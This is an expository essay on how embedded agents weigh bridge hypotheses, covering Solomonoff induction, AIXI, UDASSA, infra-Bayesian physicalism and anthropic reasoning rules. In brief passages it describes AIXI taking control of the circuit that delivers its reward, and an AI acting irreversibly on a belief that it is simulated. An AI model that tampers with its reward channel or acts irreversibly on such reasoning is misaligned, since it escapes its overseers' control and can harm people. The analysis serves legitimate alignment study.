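An agent that considers several bridge hypotheses needs a starting probability for each. One way to choose these probabilities is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and give shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964 for predicting sequences, and others have since applied it to agents that try to locate themselves in a physical world. Each program has to contain both the physics and the bridge, so the method also determines how to trade off the complexity of one against that of the other, a question Bensinger left open.

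### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

*Solomonoff induction* predicts the next bit in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the programs for some universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin n times. As long as no program is the beginning of another, all the weights together add up to at most 1. The weight of a sequence x is

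M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the weight of x followed by 0, divided by the weight of x.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs fit it. One has 10 bits and repeats 01 forever. The other has 13 bits and prints 01 three times, then only 1s. A program of n bits has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, so their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, and the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 0, the 13-bit program is ruled out by ordinary conditionalization.

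No computer can carry out the method in full. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with a version of an argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer could run a predictor that eventually learns every sequence that any program prints. Someone could then write a program that always prints the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor would never learn that sequence. Supporters of Solomonoff induction therefore treat it as an ideal for real methods to approximate.

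AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also takes actions and receives rewards. It discards every program inconsistent with its observations and rewards so far, gives shorter remaining programs more weight, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei with his video game, AIXI is outside its environment, which makes it a *Cartesian model*.

### A program with three parts

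A program that predicts an agent's observations from physics has to do more than simulate a universe. It needs three parts:

1. The physics, which consists of the laws and the initial state. If the laws involve chance, the program also needs bits that settle how the chance events turn out.
2. A pointer, which finds the agent in the simulated universe, perhaps by the place and time of its camera.
3. A readout, which turns the physical states at that place into observations, such as voltages into pixel values.

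The pointer and the readout together make up the bridge rule. AIXI's programs also need a link in the other direction, from the agent's actions to changes in its motors.

In the four-bit machine, the pointer is trivial because each state contains only one program. The readout could print 1, meaning "I see red", whenever the first two bits are 11, and 0 otherwise. A readout that checks the last two bits would be about as long, so length gives no strong reason to prefer either rule. The agent has to learn from experience which one is right.

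With larger differences in length, the prior can be very lopsided. Consider two invented hypotheses, P and Q, that fit all the observations so far:

| Hypothesis | Physics | Pointer and readout | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 bits | 300 bits | 700 bits | 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ |
| Q | 500 bits | 150 bits | 650 bits | 2⁻⁶⁵⁰ |

The odds are 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of Q, or about a million billion to one. The physics alone would favour P by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Bits of bridge and bits of physics count equally, so Cai, for example, would prefer whichever of its two hypotheses is shorter overall.

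Counting the bridge's length also penalises Bensinger's apricot hypothesis, because its bridge has to list Cai's patches one by one, at about 1.6 bits each. A hypothesis whose laws generate the patches stays the same length however many there are. Putnam's rock is penalised too, because its readout has to do all the computing and the whole program would be shorter without the rock.

A short program can run all other programs in turn, so its "universe" contains every history that any program can print. This gives it no advantage, because pointing to the output of a 650-bit program inside it takes about 650 bits.

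### UDASSA

Wei Dai and Hal Finney used the same weights to work out which observer one should expect to be. Their approach, described in Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, is named for the two ideas it combines, the universal distribution and the absolute self-selection assumption. The universal distribution gives each piece of information a *measure*, the probability that a universal machine will print it when given a random program. An *observer-moment* is a stretch of experience too short for any perceptible change. Under the assumption, you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, where those with more measure are more likely.

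According to *UDASSA* on Issa Rice's wiki, Dai first proposed the view on a mailing list but later gave it up for a different approach, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Finney described his version to the list in *UD + ASSA* (2005), and Joe Carlsmith published a long essay about the view in 2021.

Finney suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the second selects an observer to output. The second part serves as the pointer and the readout. He expects the two parts together to be much shorter than a program that contains a complete description of one observer.

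Suppose a universe consists of 1,024 cells that are equally easy to describe. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it takes 10 bits to point to one cell, so each cell has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ relative to the universe as a whole. If the same thought occurs in eight cells, eight different pointers lead to it, so its total weight is 8 × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻⁷.

Suppose another universe is equally simple but has only 16 cells, and the thought occurs in one of them, which gives it a weight of 2⁻⁴. Someone who has the thought should favour this smaller universe by 8 to 1, even though it contains fewer copies of them. When all pointers are equally long, a thought's weight depends on the share of cells in which it occurs, not the number. Other rules for counting copies give different answers.

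When pointers differ in length, a thought's weight also depends on its location. If the corner cell could be described in only 4 bits, a thought in that one cell would outweigh the same thought in eight ordinary cells. It is hard to see why an experience should count for more because it happens somewhere easy to describe.

Finney admits other difficulties. Tables and the number 3 also have measure, so the theory seems to imply that you might be one of them. He avoids this by considering only things similar to us. He is also unsure how to deal with time, because the theory weighs each moment separately and gives no rule for when you are one moment and when you are another. This is a problem for an agent that wants to predict its next experience.

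The restriction to programs also means that any universe containing a halting oracle gets probability zero, as Finney (2005) noted in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. A halting oracle is a device that can tell, for any program, whether it will ever stop, which no program can do. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai worried that an AI built on the theory could never accept that such things exist, whatever it observed. A designer could reserve some probability for universes that no program can simulate, but would then need another way to divide it among them.

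### Damage, death and the readout

Bensinger thinks that Solomonoff's method would fail for physical agents even if a computer could run it. In his view, AIXI can't represent its own thinking as a physical process that somebody might alter or destroy, because its bridge always has it observe n whenever the environment's program prints n. He imagines AIXI dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. None of its hypotheses predicts that its observations will stop when the anvil lands.

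A defender of AIXI can reply that the program already contains the missing bridge. A program with three parts simulates the camera and the computer as ordinary physical objects, and its readout connects them to what the agent sees. If AIXI tampers with its wiring and its observations change, programs whose readout follows the wiring will predict the change and gain weight relative to those whose readout doesn't. Such a program could also predict that a blow to the camera will turn the image black, or that a blow to the motors will make the robot's arm stop responding.

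This reply works well for damage to senses and motors, but less well for death. Once the anvil has crushed the computer, the readout has no voltages to read, but the program must still print something. Its output then depends on how the readout happens to handle missing input, and the agent has no experience that could correct this, because it has survived everything so far.

Letting programs stop doesn't fully solve the problem. Some programs in the standard theory stop printing, so the weights of the two possible next bits can add up to less than the weight of the sequence so far. Sterkenburg mentions attempts to interpret the missing probability as something like the chance that the universe ends. But Bensinger points out that an instruction to halt takes extra bits, and an agent whose observations have never stopped has no data to justify the extra length. As the anvil falls, the agent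 would still give most of its probability to programs that go on printing.

Damage to the agent's thinking is also hard to represent, because AIXI's planning formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. If somebody were about to corrupt its memory, it could at best predict that its motors would stop responding to its commands.

Bensinger also objects to AIXI's goal. Its reward is one of its inputs, so it would take control of the circuit that delivers the reward if it could. A better bridge rule would help an agent with goals about the outside world work out when it had achieved them, but AIXI has no such goals, so the rule would not change this behavior.

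### Dust, towels and the price of a bridge

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, accept that a program can contain a bridge but object that the bridge probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. The laws can be short because no observer has a special role in them, but for the same reason they don't specify where the agent is or how its camera encodes light. Physicists prefer theories with simple laws, while Solomonoff's method applies the preference for simplicity to the laws and the bridge together. If the bridge is longer than the laws, the success of simple laws in physics is a poor argument for the method.

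In one of their examples, a link between the agent's observations and a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard to describe as a link between those observations and a robot's computer. In the universe with 1,024 cells, for instance, it takes 10 bits to point to either the robot's cell or a cell full of dust. Before it has any data, the agent therefore considers it about equally plausible that it is a robot or a clump of dust.

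The agent would soon drop the dust hypothesis, because dust is disorderly. A short readout applied to it produces noise, while a camera produces orderly pictures. If the robot hypothesis correctly predicts 100 bits with certainty and the dust hypothesis gives each of them a probability of 1/2, the odds shift toward the robot hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Kosoy and Appel agree that Solomonoff induction is very good at eliminating such hypotheses, but they object to its starting point. They think an agent that knows its own source code should look for places where that code is running, and a clump of dust isn't one of them. That seems reasonable for an agent that may take its source code as given, but an agent that had to discover its code by observation would still need a bridge to do so.

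The towel example is harder to answer. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, and all its pixels turn black for the first time. The agent might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. No physicist would take this seriously, because a camera is not a special object in physics.

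However, such an exception adds few bits to a program that already contains a bridge. Hypothesis P uses 300 bits to turn physical states into pixels. Once it has the pixels, adding "if they are all black, change the constant" might take only 20 more bits, which would give the modified hypothesis odds of about one in a million relative to the original. Without a bridge, the program would first have to define the camera in physical terms, so the exception would take about 320 bits and the odds would be 1 in 2³²⁰. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan adds that the constant could change to a simpler number, in which case the exception would add even fewer bits.

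Physics could change in many ways after the pixels turn black, and the weights of all these hypotheses add up, even if each is only one in a million. The agent can discard them once the towel falls and nothing else happens, but not before. There are also many other events that it has never seen and that are easy to describe in terms of pixels.

Kosoy and Appel also argue that a Cartesian agent can't ask where it came from, because it takes its own existence for granted. People favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why we exist, and they use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. This objection seems weaker against UDASSA than against AIXI. In the example with the cells, a universe gets more credit if the thought occurs in a larger share of its cells, so a theory that makes observers like us common has an advantage over an equally simple theory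 that makes them rare.

Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI cannot learn to think of itself as physical, even though its prior includes every computable hypothesis. The hypothesis they have in mind would have to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has no finite source code because no computer can run it. Kosoy told Filan that other Cartesian agents may be able to learn this if they have access to a computer that can run a short version of their own code. Kosoy and Appel's own theory has no bridge rule whose length must be counted, because it uses a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, to determine which computations the physical world runs.

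### How soon an agent makes up for the extra bits

A common reply to these objections is that an agent soon learns a bridge of a few hundred bits, and after that the penalty for its length no longer matters. A theorem supports this. Let the loss of a prediction be −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits. If a hypothesis has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weighted mixture of all hypotheses gives every sequence at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. Taking logarithms, Sterkenburg shows that the total loss of the mixture exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most n bits, no matter how long the sequence is.

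If P is the correct hypothesis, the agent's extra loss is at most 700 bits over its whole life, and the bridge accounts for 300 of them. A single 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image contains 10,000 bits, so if the images are informative enough, the agent could learn its bridge almost immediately.

Kosoy and Appel answer that the theorem is about prediction, and that learning by acting can take much longer. Suppose an agent can keep guessing a ten-digit password but gets a reward only when it enters the right one. The password contains 33 bits of information, but each wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so the agent needs about five billion attempts on average. They also point out that practical algorithms need computing time for every hypothesis they test, and longer descriptions mean more hypotheses.

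The theorem also limits only the total loss, so the agent could make all of its mistakes at once. It could predict perfectly for years and then, at one crucial moment, assign a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ to what actually happens without exceeding the bound. Once the agent has eliminated the junk, the remaining hypotheses agree about nearly everything, and it may be slow to get data that distinguishes them. This matters most if one of them makes the same predictions as the truth until a mistake would do serious harm.

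### Why simulations can have shorter bridges

Kosoy and Appel think that hypotheses of this sort could start out with an enormous advantage. Suppose another universe has simple laws and contains intelligent beings who simulate an agent with exactly the same observations as our agent. They might store those observations somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics. A program could then simulate their universe and read the observations from there. It would not need to specify where a particular camera is in our universe or how its voltages encode light, because the simulators would have worked that out. The program also doesn't need extra bits to describe the simulators, since they arise from the laws of their universe.

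If the physics of the simulators' universe took 450 bits to describe, and the pointer and readout another 150, the total would be 600 bits, which is 100 less than P. If these were the only two hypotheses, the agent would then favor being in a simulation by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Kosoy also uses a 100-bit difference as an example in her interview with Filan, where she credits Christiano with discovering the problem.

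While the simulation copies the real world faithfully, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so their relative odds don't change. But the agent's expectations about the future depend on what it thinks the simulators will do, and the simulators could stop copying the real world at any time. If the agent expects them to stop and they don't, this refutes the simulation hypothesis, but by then the agent may have done something it can't undo.

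Kosoy argues that this belief would be a mistake because a person could have the same evidence as the AI, seen from a different position, and rightly conclude that the AI is not in a simulation. The AI disagrees only because its prior measures how hard it is to describe the AI's own observations. If the prior is right, the AI probably is in a simulation, but the disagreement is a good reason to distrust the prior, at least for anyone who thinks that observers with the same evidence should agree.

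The size of the advantage is much less clear. Nobody knows whether beings in simpler universes would want to run such simulations, or whether they could work out which agents to simulate. If they simulated many agents, the pointer would need extra bits to pick out this one. Kosoy concedes that the idea seems absurd at first but finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

Hypotheses need some penalty for the length of their bridges. Removing it would take away the simulators' advantage, but the short program that runs all other programs would then fit every possible history, because the agent could pick out any of its outputs without penalty. In Solomonoff's method, the penalty also favours simulations whose outputs are easy to find.

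### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the programming language. If a language had a built-in instruction that shortened P's bridge from 300 bits to 200, P would take 600 bits and Q would still take 650. Odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of Q would become 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of P.

Supporters of the method usually appeal to the *invariance theorem*. Since any universal machine can simulate any other, the shortest description of a sequence in one language is longer than in another by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. For two fixed languages, the difference per bit of the sequence therefore approaches zero as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg points out that the theorem is less reassuring if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, because the difference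 can then be as large as we like. Both an agent with a finite history and a designer comparing two particular bridges are in that position.

The choice of language matters less for prediction as data accumulates. If a computable process generates the observations, the predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1, whatever the language. But the predictions can be correct even if the bridge is wrong. The language sets the initial odds of the deck of cards over the record of colours, and no amount of data will change them.

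Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method predicts well. The proof of convergence requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, and many other weightings meet that requirement. So even if an agent using the method predicted very well, this would not show that the shorter of two bridges is more likely to be true.

A real agent can't rely on convergence either, because it has to use a computable approximation. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction in some language, and no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg credits Sven Neth with noticing that supporters of Solomonoff induction can therefore say that approximations overcome the problem of computability, or that convergence overcomes the dependence on language, but not both.

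There may be independent arguments that one language is the most natural. Sterkenburg suspects these would amount to arguments for particular assumptions about the world, and he recommends thinking about those assumptions directly. For example, an agent with a camera might assume that it is more likely to be a robot than a clump of dust. A language with a short expression for "the nearest computer" builds in this assumption, while a language that can only describe places by their coordinates does not.

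## When several beings in the model have the same experience

A physical hypothesis and a bridge rule together determine where in the model an experience occurs. If the hypothesis describes ten computers running the same program, the two might imply that the third and the eighth see red. But the agent's evidence is "I see red", and neither the hypothesis nor the rule specifies which computer is "I". When a model contains several candidates, the agent needs another rule to convert the locations of the experience into a probability for its own evidence.

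### Evidence with a point of view

*Centred evidence* is evidence about the agent's own place in the world, such as "I see red now", rather than about the world as a whole. Schwarz (2026), in *Integrating centred information*, points out that all sensory information is centred. Photoreceptors respond to light the same way wherever and whenever it reaches them, so someone who has forgotten who they are or what day it is can't find out by looking at a red wall.

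An agent can't simply accept such information as it comes. When Schwarz holds up a pencil, his visual system might convey "pencil 5 cm ahead", but he comes to believe that the pencil is 5 cm in front of his eyes. The difference would be obvious if somebody moved his eyes to another place and connected them to his brain by radio. It also matters in ordinary life, because thunder reaches us later than lightning. Schwarz suggests giving each input channel a tag, so that the agent updates on "red wall ahead of organ A", and he thinks his imaginary propositions could serve as these tags. The bridge rule then has to link each tag to the surroundings of the right organ, which may be far from the computer running the agent.

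Schwarz argues in *The tyranny of the objective* that all ordinary evidence and belief is centred. We learn that it is raining here, and only then infer that it rains somewhere in the history of the world. He thinks philosophers create difficulties for themselves by treating beliefs about "I" and "now" as a special case with special rules. Much of the literature starts from probabilities for complete worlds and then adds rules for these beliefs, and the rules disagree with one another even in very simple cases.

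### One process against ten

Suppose H1 describes a world with one process and H2 a world with ten. Each process has a certain thought with probability 1/10, independently of the others. The agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, and then it has the thought.

| Rule | Weight under H1 | Weight under H2 | New probability of H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the thought occurring somewhere | 0.1 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 0.651 | about 0.87 |
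| Treat oneself as a randomly chosen process | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Weight by the expected number of occurrences | 0.1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10/11, about 0.91 |

Each rule correctly answers a different question. In 1,000 worlds of each kind, the thought would occur in about 100 of the H1 worlds and 651 of the H2 worlds, so 87 percent of the worlds that contain it would be H2 worlds. It would occur about 100 times in the H1 worlds and 1,000 times in the H2 worlds, so 10/11 of the occurrences would be in H2 worlds. If somebody picks a world at random, then a random process in it, and that process has the thought, the world is equally likely to be of either kind. The agent has to decide which of these cases its situation resembles, even though nobody picked the agent.

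### Conditioning on the thought occurring somewhere

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, defends a version of the first rule. Under *full non-indexical conditioning*, an agent updates on the fact that someone with all of its memories exists, and ignores the further fact that this someone is itself. The word "full" is important, because a coarser description of the same experience fits more processes and leads to a different answer:

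| Description | Chance for each process | Expected matches under H2 | New probability of H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I see a colour" | 1 | 10 | 1/2 |
| "I see a warm colour" | 1/2 | 5 | 0.67 |
| "I see red" | 1/10 | 1 | 0.87 |
| "I see red", with some detailed memories | 1/1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The other two rules give 1/2 and 10/11 in every row, since the chance for each process affects H1 and H2 equally. Under the first rule, the agent can change its conclusion by leaving out details. Neal recommends conditioning on every detail, arguing that including an irrelevant one does no harm, while leaving out a relevant one can.

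He illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely at first. Each subject sits in a separate room and tosses a coin three times. One of them gets heads, tails, tails. If this subject conditions only on somebody having recorded that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069, and that of a single subject falls to 0.0093. This seems wrong, because the subject had to get some sequence, and this one is unrelated to the number of subjects. If the subject also conditions on their hair colour, their school and their opinion of rice pudding, each number n gets the probability n/210, or about 0.095 for 20 subjects and 0.005 for one. The particular sequence no longer matters, and the subject's recruitment is evidence for a large experiment, as it should be.

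The first rule fails when the world is large enough for every experience to occur somewhere. Suppose a world contains a million processes, and an agent that sees red wants to know whether 90 percent of them see red or only 10 percent. Somebody would almost certainly see red either way, so the agent learns nothing under the first rule. Under the other two, seeing red favours the 90 percent hypothesis by 9 to 1. Nick Bostrom has used this problem to argue that scientists must take into account that *they* made an observation. In a vast universe, every possible misleading result happens to some observer, through faulty equipment or freak events, so the fact that someone got a certain result is no evidence of anything.

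Neal replies that a scientist's evidence also includes all their other memories. If each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons stores just one bit, there are about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. Even on generous assumptions, the observable universe contains only about 10⁴² observers over its whole history. Another observer with the same memories but a different result is therefore extremely unlikely unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Neal doesn't dismiss that possibility, but he warns that it would raise other problems. For instance, if everything happens somewhere, it is unclear why anyone should strive for a good outcome here.

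This rule works for people because their memories are so detailed. A program with four bits has only 16 possible states, and a world with a hundred such programs in random states has a 99.8 percent chance of containing any given state. The rule therefore fails for simple agents even in small worlds.

### Treating oneself as a random observer

Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption* is that an observer should reason as if it were randomly drawn from all the observers in some *reference class*. This solves the problem of the vast universe, because most observers' results are roughly right, so a randomly chosen observer's results probably are too. If the reference class is the ten processes, the assumption gives the second row of the first table. UDASSA gives the same row if each process occupies one cell, the cells are equally easy to describe, and there are no other cells.

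But the answer depends on who else is in the class, even when the processes stay the same. Suppose both worlds also contain 1,000 people, none of whom ever has the program's thought. If the class includes them, the chance of being a process with the thought is 1/1,001 × 1/10 under H1 and 10/1,010 × 1/10 under H2. The second is 9.9 times the first, so the probability of H2 rises to 0.91 instead of staying at 1/2.

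The *Doomsday argument* illustrates this problem. Suppose that either 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans will ever live, that both seem equally likely, and that you are roughly the 60 billionth. If you are a random draw from all humans, your chance of being in that position is 1 in 10¹¹ in the first case and 1 in 10¹⁴ in the second, so the odds on the larger population fall from even to 1 to 1,000. Neal finds this absurd, mainly because the result depends on whether the class you are drawn from includes other great apes, or descendants with computers in their brains. These look like ethical judgements about who is one of us, and he doesn't see how they could be evidence about whether we will colonise the galaxy.

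Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a rule they call full indexical conditioning, which multiplies two factors:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) · P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

The first factor is Neal's and the second is self-sampling. In their main example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance ε of having exactly Alice's memories, so the first factor is ε times the Welsh population. The second is 1 divided by the combined population. Their product is ε times the Welsh share of the combined population. If Alice initially considered every share equally likely, the probability that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

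Brewer and colleagues argue that enlarging the class to the United Kingdom and North America is harmless, even though it changes the denominator. The Welsh share of the larger total is the British share multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain, and Alice's evidence supports high values of both. They conclude that any class will do if it is large enough for the question. They also accept the Doomsday argument's factor of 1/N, which they regard as modest.

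Their reply works for proportions if Alice's starting beliefs about them are reasonable. It seems to fail when the hypotheses specify numbers. H1 and H2 fix the number of processes, and both include the 1,000 people, so there are no unknown proportions to offset the effect of including the people. Including them still moves the answer from 1/2 to 0.91.

### Counting existence as evidence

The third rule removes this dependence. According to the *self-indication assumption*, an agent should take its own existence as evidence that there are many observers, and so multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. Self-sampling then multiplies this by the share of those observers who match the evidence:

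number in class × (matches / number in class) = matches

The size of the reference class cancels as long as the class includes everyone who could have had the evidence. With or without the 1,000 people, the agent compares 0.1 expected matches with 1. When exact matches are rare, the result also agrees with Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, as the last row of the second table suggests. Neal prefers his rule because it reaches this result without a reference class.

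He supports the shared result with Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday with a drug and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? If she treats herself as a random draw from her own awakenings, the answer is 1/2, because she was sure to wake whichever way the coin landed. If she also counts her existence at that moment as evidence, the answer is 1/3, because tails leads to twice as many awakenings.

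Neal adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room and takes the same drug, but wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he finds Beauty awake, he should favour tails by 2 to 1, because she wakes on both days if the coin landed tails but on only one if it landed heads. Beauty knows everything he knows, so it is hard to see why she should disagree. Neal also describes a case without drugs. A sailor with a lover in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If he is to have only one child, the mother will be the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook. A child who has never seen the guidebook should give probability 1/3 to being the only one, because its birth was certain if the sailor had two children and had a chance of 1/2 if he had one.

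Bostrom's objection to self-indication is the *presumptuous philosopher*. Two cosmological theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication favours the first by a trillion to one, and still favours it even if experiments appear to refute it, because the chance that the experiments are mistaken or fraudulent is far greater than one in a trillion.

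Neal's answer depends on how the theories differ. If they agree about the size of the universe but not about how common observers are, he thinks the philosopher may be right. His example is a theory by Marochnik on which planets like Earth form only in a special region of the galaxy. If that region contains 1 percent of the stars, then under self-indication the odds start at 100 to 1 against the theory. They return to even if humans find that the Sun is in the region. Under self-sampling alone, with planet-dwellers as the reference class, the odds start even and the discovery raises them to 100 to 1 in favour.

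To decide between these, Neal imagines that small communities of intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun would take the existence of humans as evidence against Marochnik's theory, since only 1 percent of stars would have such neighbours if it were true. When they learned that the Sun is in the special region, they would return to even odds. We reason the same way about a fish that may live only in acidic lakes, since finding it in an acidic lake doesn't help us decide whether it lives only there. Humans who discussed the matter with the beings in the Sun would have the same evidence, and self-indication is the rule that brings the humans to the same odds.

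Neal shows that humans and star-dwellers who use only self-sampling also agree with each other if their reference class includes both groups. He objects that their conclusion then depends on the number of star-dwellers, which seems irrelevant to a theory about planets. This objection is fair, but it is weaker than a charge of inconsistency, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks.

Neal has no such story when the theories differ in the size of the universe. Star-dwellers would share the philosopher's trillionfold preference for the larger universe and find it just as hard to believe. Neal instead argues that nobody has a sound basis for assigning priors to such theories. This is a reason to distrust any odds about them, including those his rule produces, so the objection still has force.

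Brewer and colleagues also raise this objection against Neal's rule. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and initially gives equal weight to every order of magnitude for the probability that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, she conditions on the existence of someone with her memories, and this alone makes her 99.9 percent sure that the probability is above one in a thousand. Under Brewer and colleagues' rule, she can exclude only values so low that the universe would probably contain no observers.

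The preference for more observers is limited when observers can affect one another. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that self-indication favours a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the lack of any sign of aliens. In a simple model by Neal, the probability that somebody with your memories exists is p · exp(−fpV), where p measures how easily a species like ours arises and fpV is the expected number of other species that would have colonised Earth or made themselves known to us by now. The probability is highest when that number is 1. If life were more common than that, someone else would probably have interfered. This limits the philosopher's confidence about our neighbourhood, but not about regions too distant to affect us.

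### Starting with probabilities for places

Schwarz would rather ask what prior an agent should have over *centred worlds*, each a world with a marked place in it. He applies this to an argument by Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell that our evidence supports the existence of many universes. In his simplified version, there are either one or two universes, and each has a chance p of containing an observer. With p = 0.1, the probability of exactly one inhabited universe is 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. If an empty second universe doesn't change the probability of our evidence, the evidence favours two universes.

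Schwarz objects that no plausible prior makes all these assumptions true together. If the prior includes only inhabited places, then a lone universe is certain to be inhabited, and the figure of 0.1 is wrong. If the prior also includes empty places, an empty second universe matters, because the marked place might be there. If each of the two universes gets half the weight, the probability that the marked place is inhabited is 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.1, the same as with one universe, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

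Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell avoid the dilemma by including only inhabited places. If a world has no inhabited places, they put the marker on a dummy. Schwarz accepts that this is consistent but considers it entirely implausible as an account of rational priors. Brewer and colleagues similarly compare their rule to a simulation that selects one of its inhabitants at random, or returns "none" if it is empty.

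In the example with one process and ten, the choice of candidates matters as much as the choice between the named rules. If every process is a candidate, the probability of H2 stays at 1/2. If only processes that have the thought are candidates, and a dummy candidate is added to worlds where none does, the probability of the thought is 0.1 with one process and 0.651 with ten, and the probability of H2 rises to 0.87. Starting with centred worlds makes these assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show which of them is rational.

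### Making the choice part of the theory

The physicists Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, propose treating the rule as a hypothesis. They consider a universe so large that it contains several copies of all the data humanity possesses. A complete theory T makes third-person predictions about what will happen to each copy, but scientists need first-person predictions of what *they* will see next. To get them, they must assign a probability ξᵢ to being the i-th copy. Srednicki and Hartle call this assignment a *xerographic distribution*, after the photocopying process. Scientists can test T only together with ξ, because first-person predictions require both.

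Their earlier paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), calculates this by multiplying the third-person probability of each possible arrangement of observers by the xerographic distribution ξ and adding up the results. For the ten processes, let P(k) be the probability that k of them have the thought. If an agent is equally likely to be any of the ten, its chance of having the thought is the sum of P(k) · k/10. The average of k is 1, so the result is 0.1, as under self-sampling. The choice of ξ doesn't affect the result here because all ten processes are equally likely to have the thought, but it would if some were more likely than others.

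Srednicki and Hartle's main example involves *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance fluctuations of matter and have memories that record nothing real. Suppose a theory predicts that one ordinary observer and 99 Boltzmann brains have our data, and that the brains' next experiences will all be chaotic. With a uniform ξ, the probability that our next moment will be orderly is only 1/100. With ξ = 1 for the ordinary observer and 0 for the brains, that probability is 1. If both distributions start with probability 1/2, a single orderly moment raises the probability of the second to 100/101. Srednicki and Hartle see no reason why ξ should be the one assumption that is never wrong, though other physicists would keep the uniform distribution and reject the theory. As *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) explains, Srednicki and Hartle give T and ξ independent priors,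 so that different distributions can be compared under the same theory.

Testing ξ differs somewhat from testing T. Suppose a theory predicts ten copies, each of which will see a different colour next. Each copy gives equal prior probability to eleven distributions, the uniform one and the ten that put all the weight on a single copy. After seeing its colour, each copy assigns probability 10/11 to the distribution that puts all the weight on itself. All ten have reasoned correctly, yet they favour ten different distributions in the same world. It seems more natural to say that each has discovered which copy it is than that each has discovered a law.

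Every rule that counts observers has a further problem in an infinite universe, because the ratio of ordinary observers to Boltzmann brains depends on which regions one counts first. Cosmologists haven't agreed on how to do the count. Srednicki and Hartle add that solving this *measure problem* would still leave the choice of ξ open.

### Simulated agents

The bridge rule determines whether simulated agents are candidates. An agent that accepts the identity theory can exclude them, but a functionalist agent has to weigh simulated and ordinary beings against each other.

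Bostrom's 2003 *simulation argument* assigns probabilities by counting the beings who have the same experience. In the simplified version in Schwarz's *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, we will probably create many simulated beings, some of whom have experiences just like mine. I am equally likely to be any of the beings with those experiences, so I am probably simulated. Bostrom's own conclusion is more cautious, because civilisations might die out before they can run such simulations, or choose not to. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the probability that we are simulated at around 20 percent.

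Uncertainty of this kind lowers the probability by an amount that depends on the counting rule. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that there are no simulations of beings like itself and that there are 1,000 for every ordinary being. If it divides each hypothesis's probability evenly among the candidates in it, the probability that it is simulated is 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or just under one half. Kipping (2020) gets a similar result by averaging over the two kinds of hypothesis, with the probability approaching one half from below as the number of simulations grows. If the agent also counts its existence as evidence for more observers, the probability is 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998. Neal observes that his rule might favour simulations too, since they would give the agent's memories more chances to occur.

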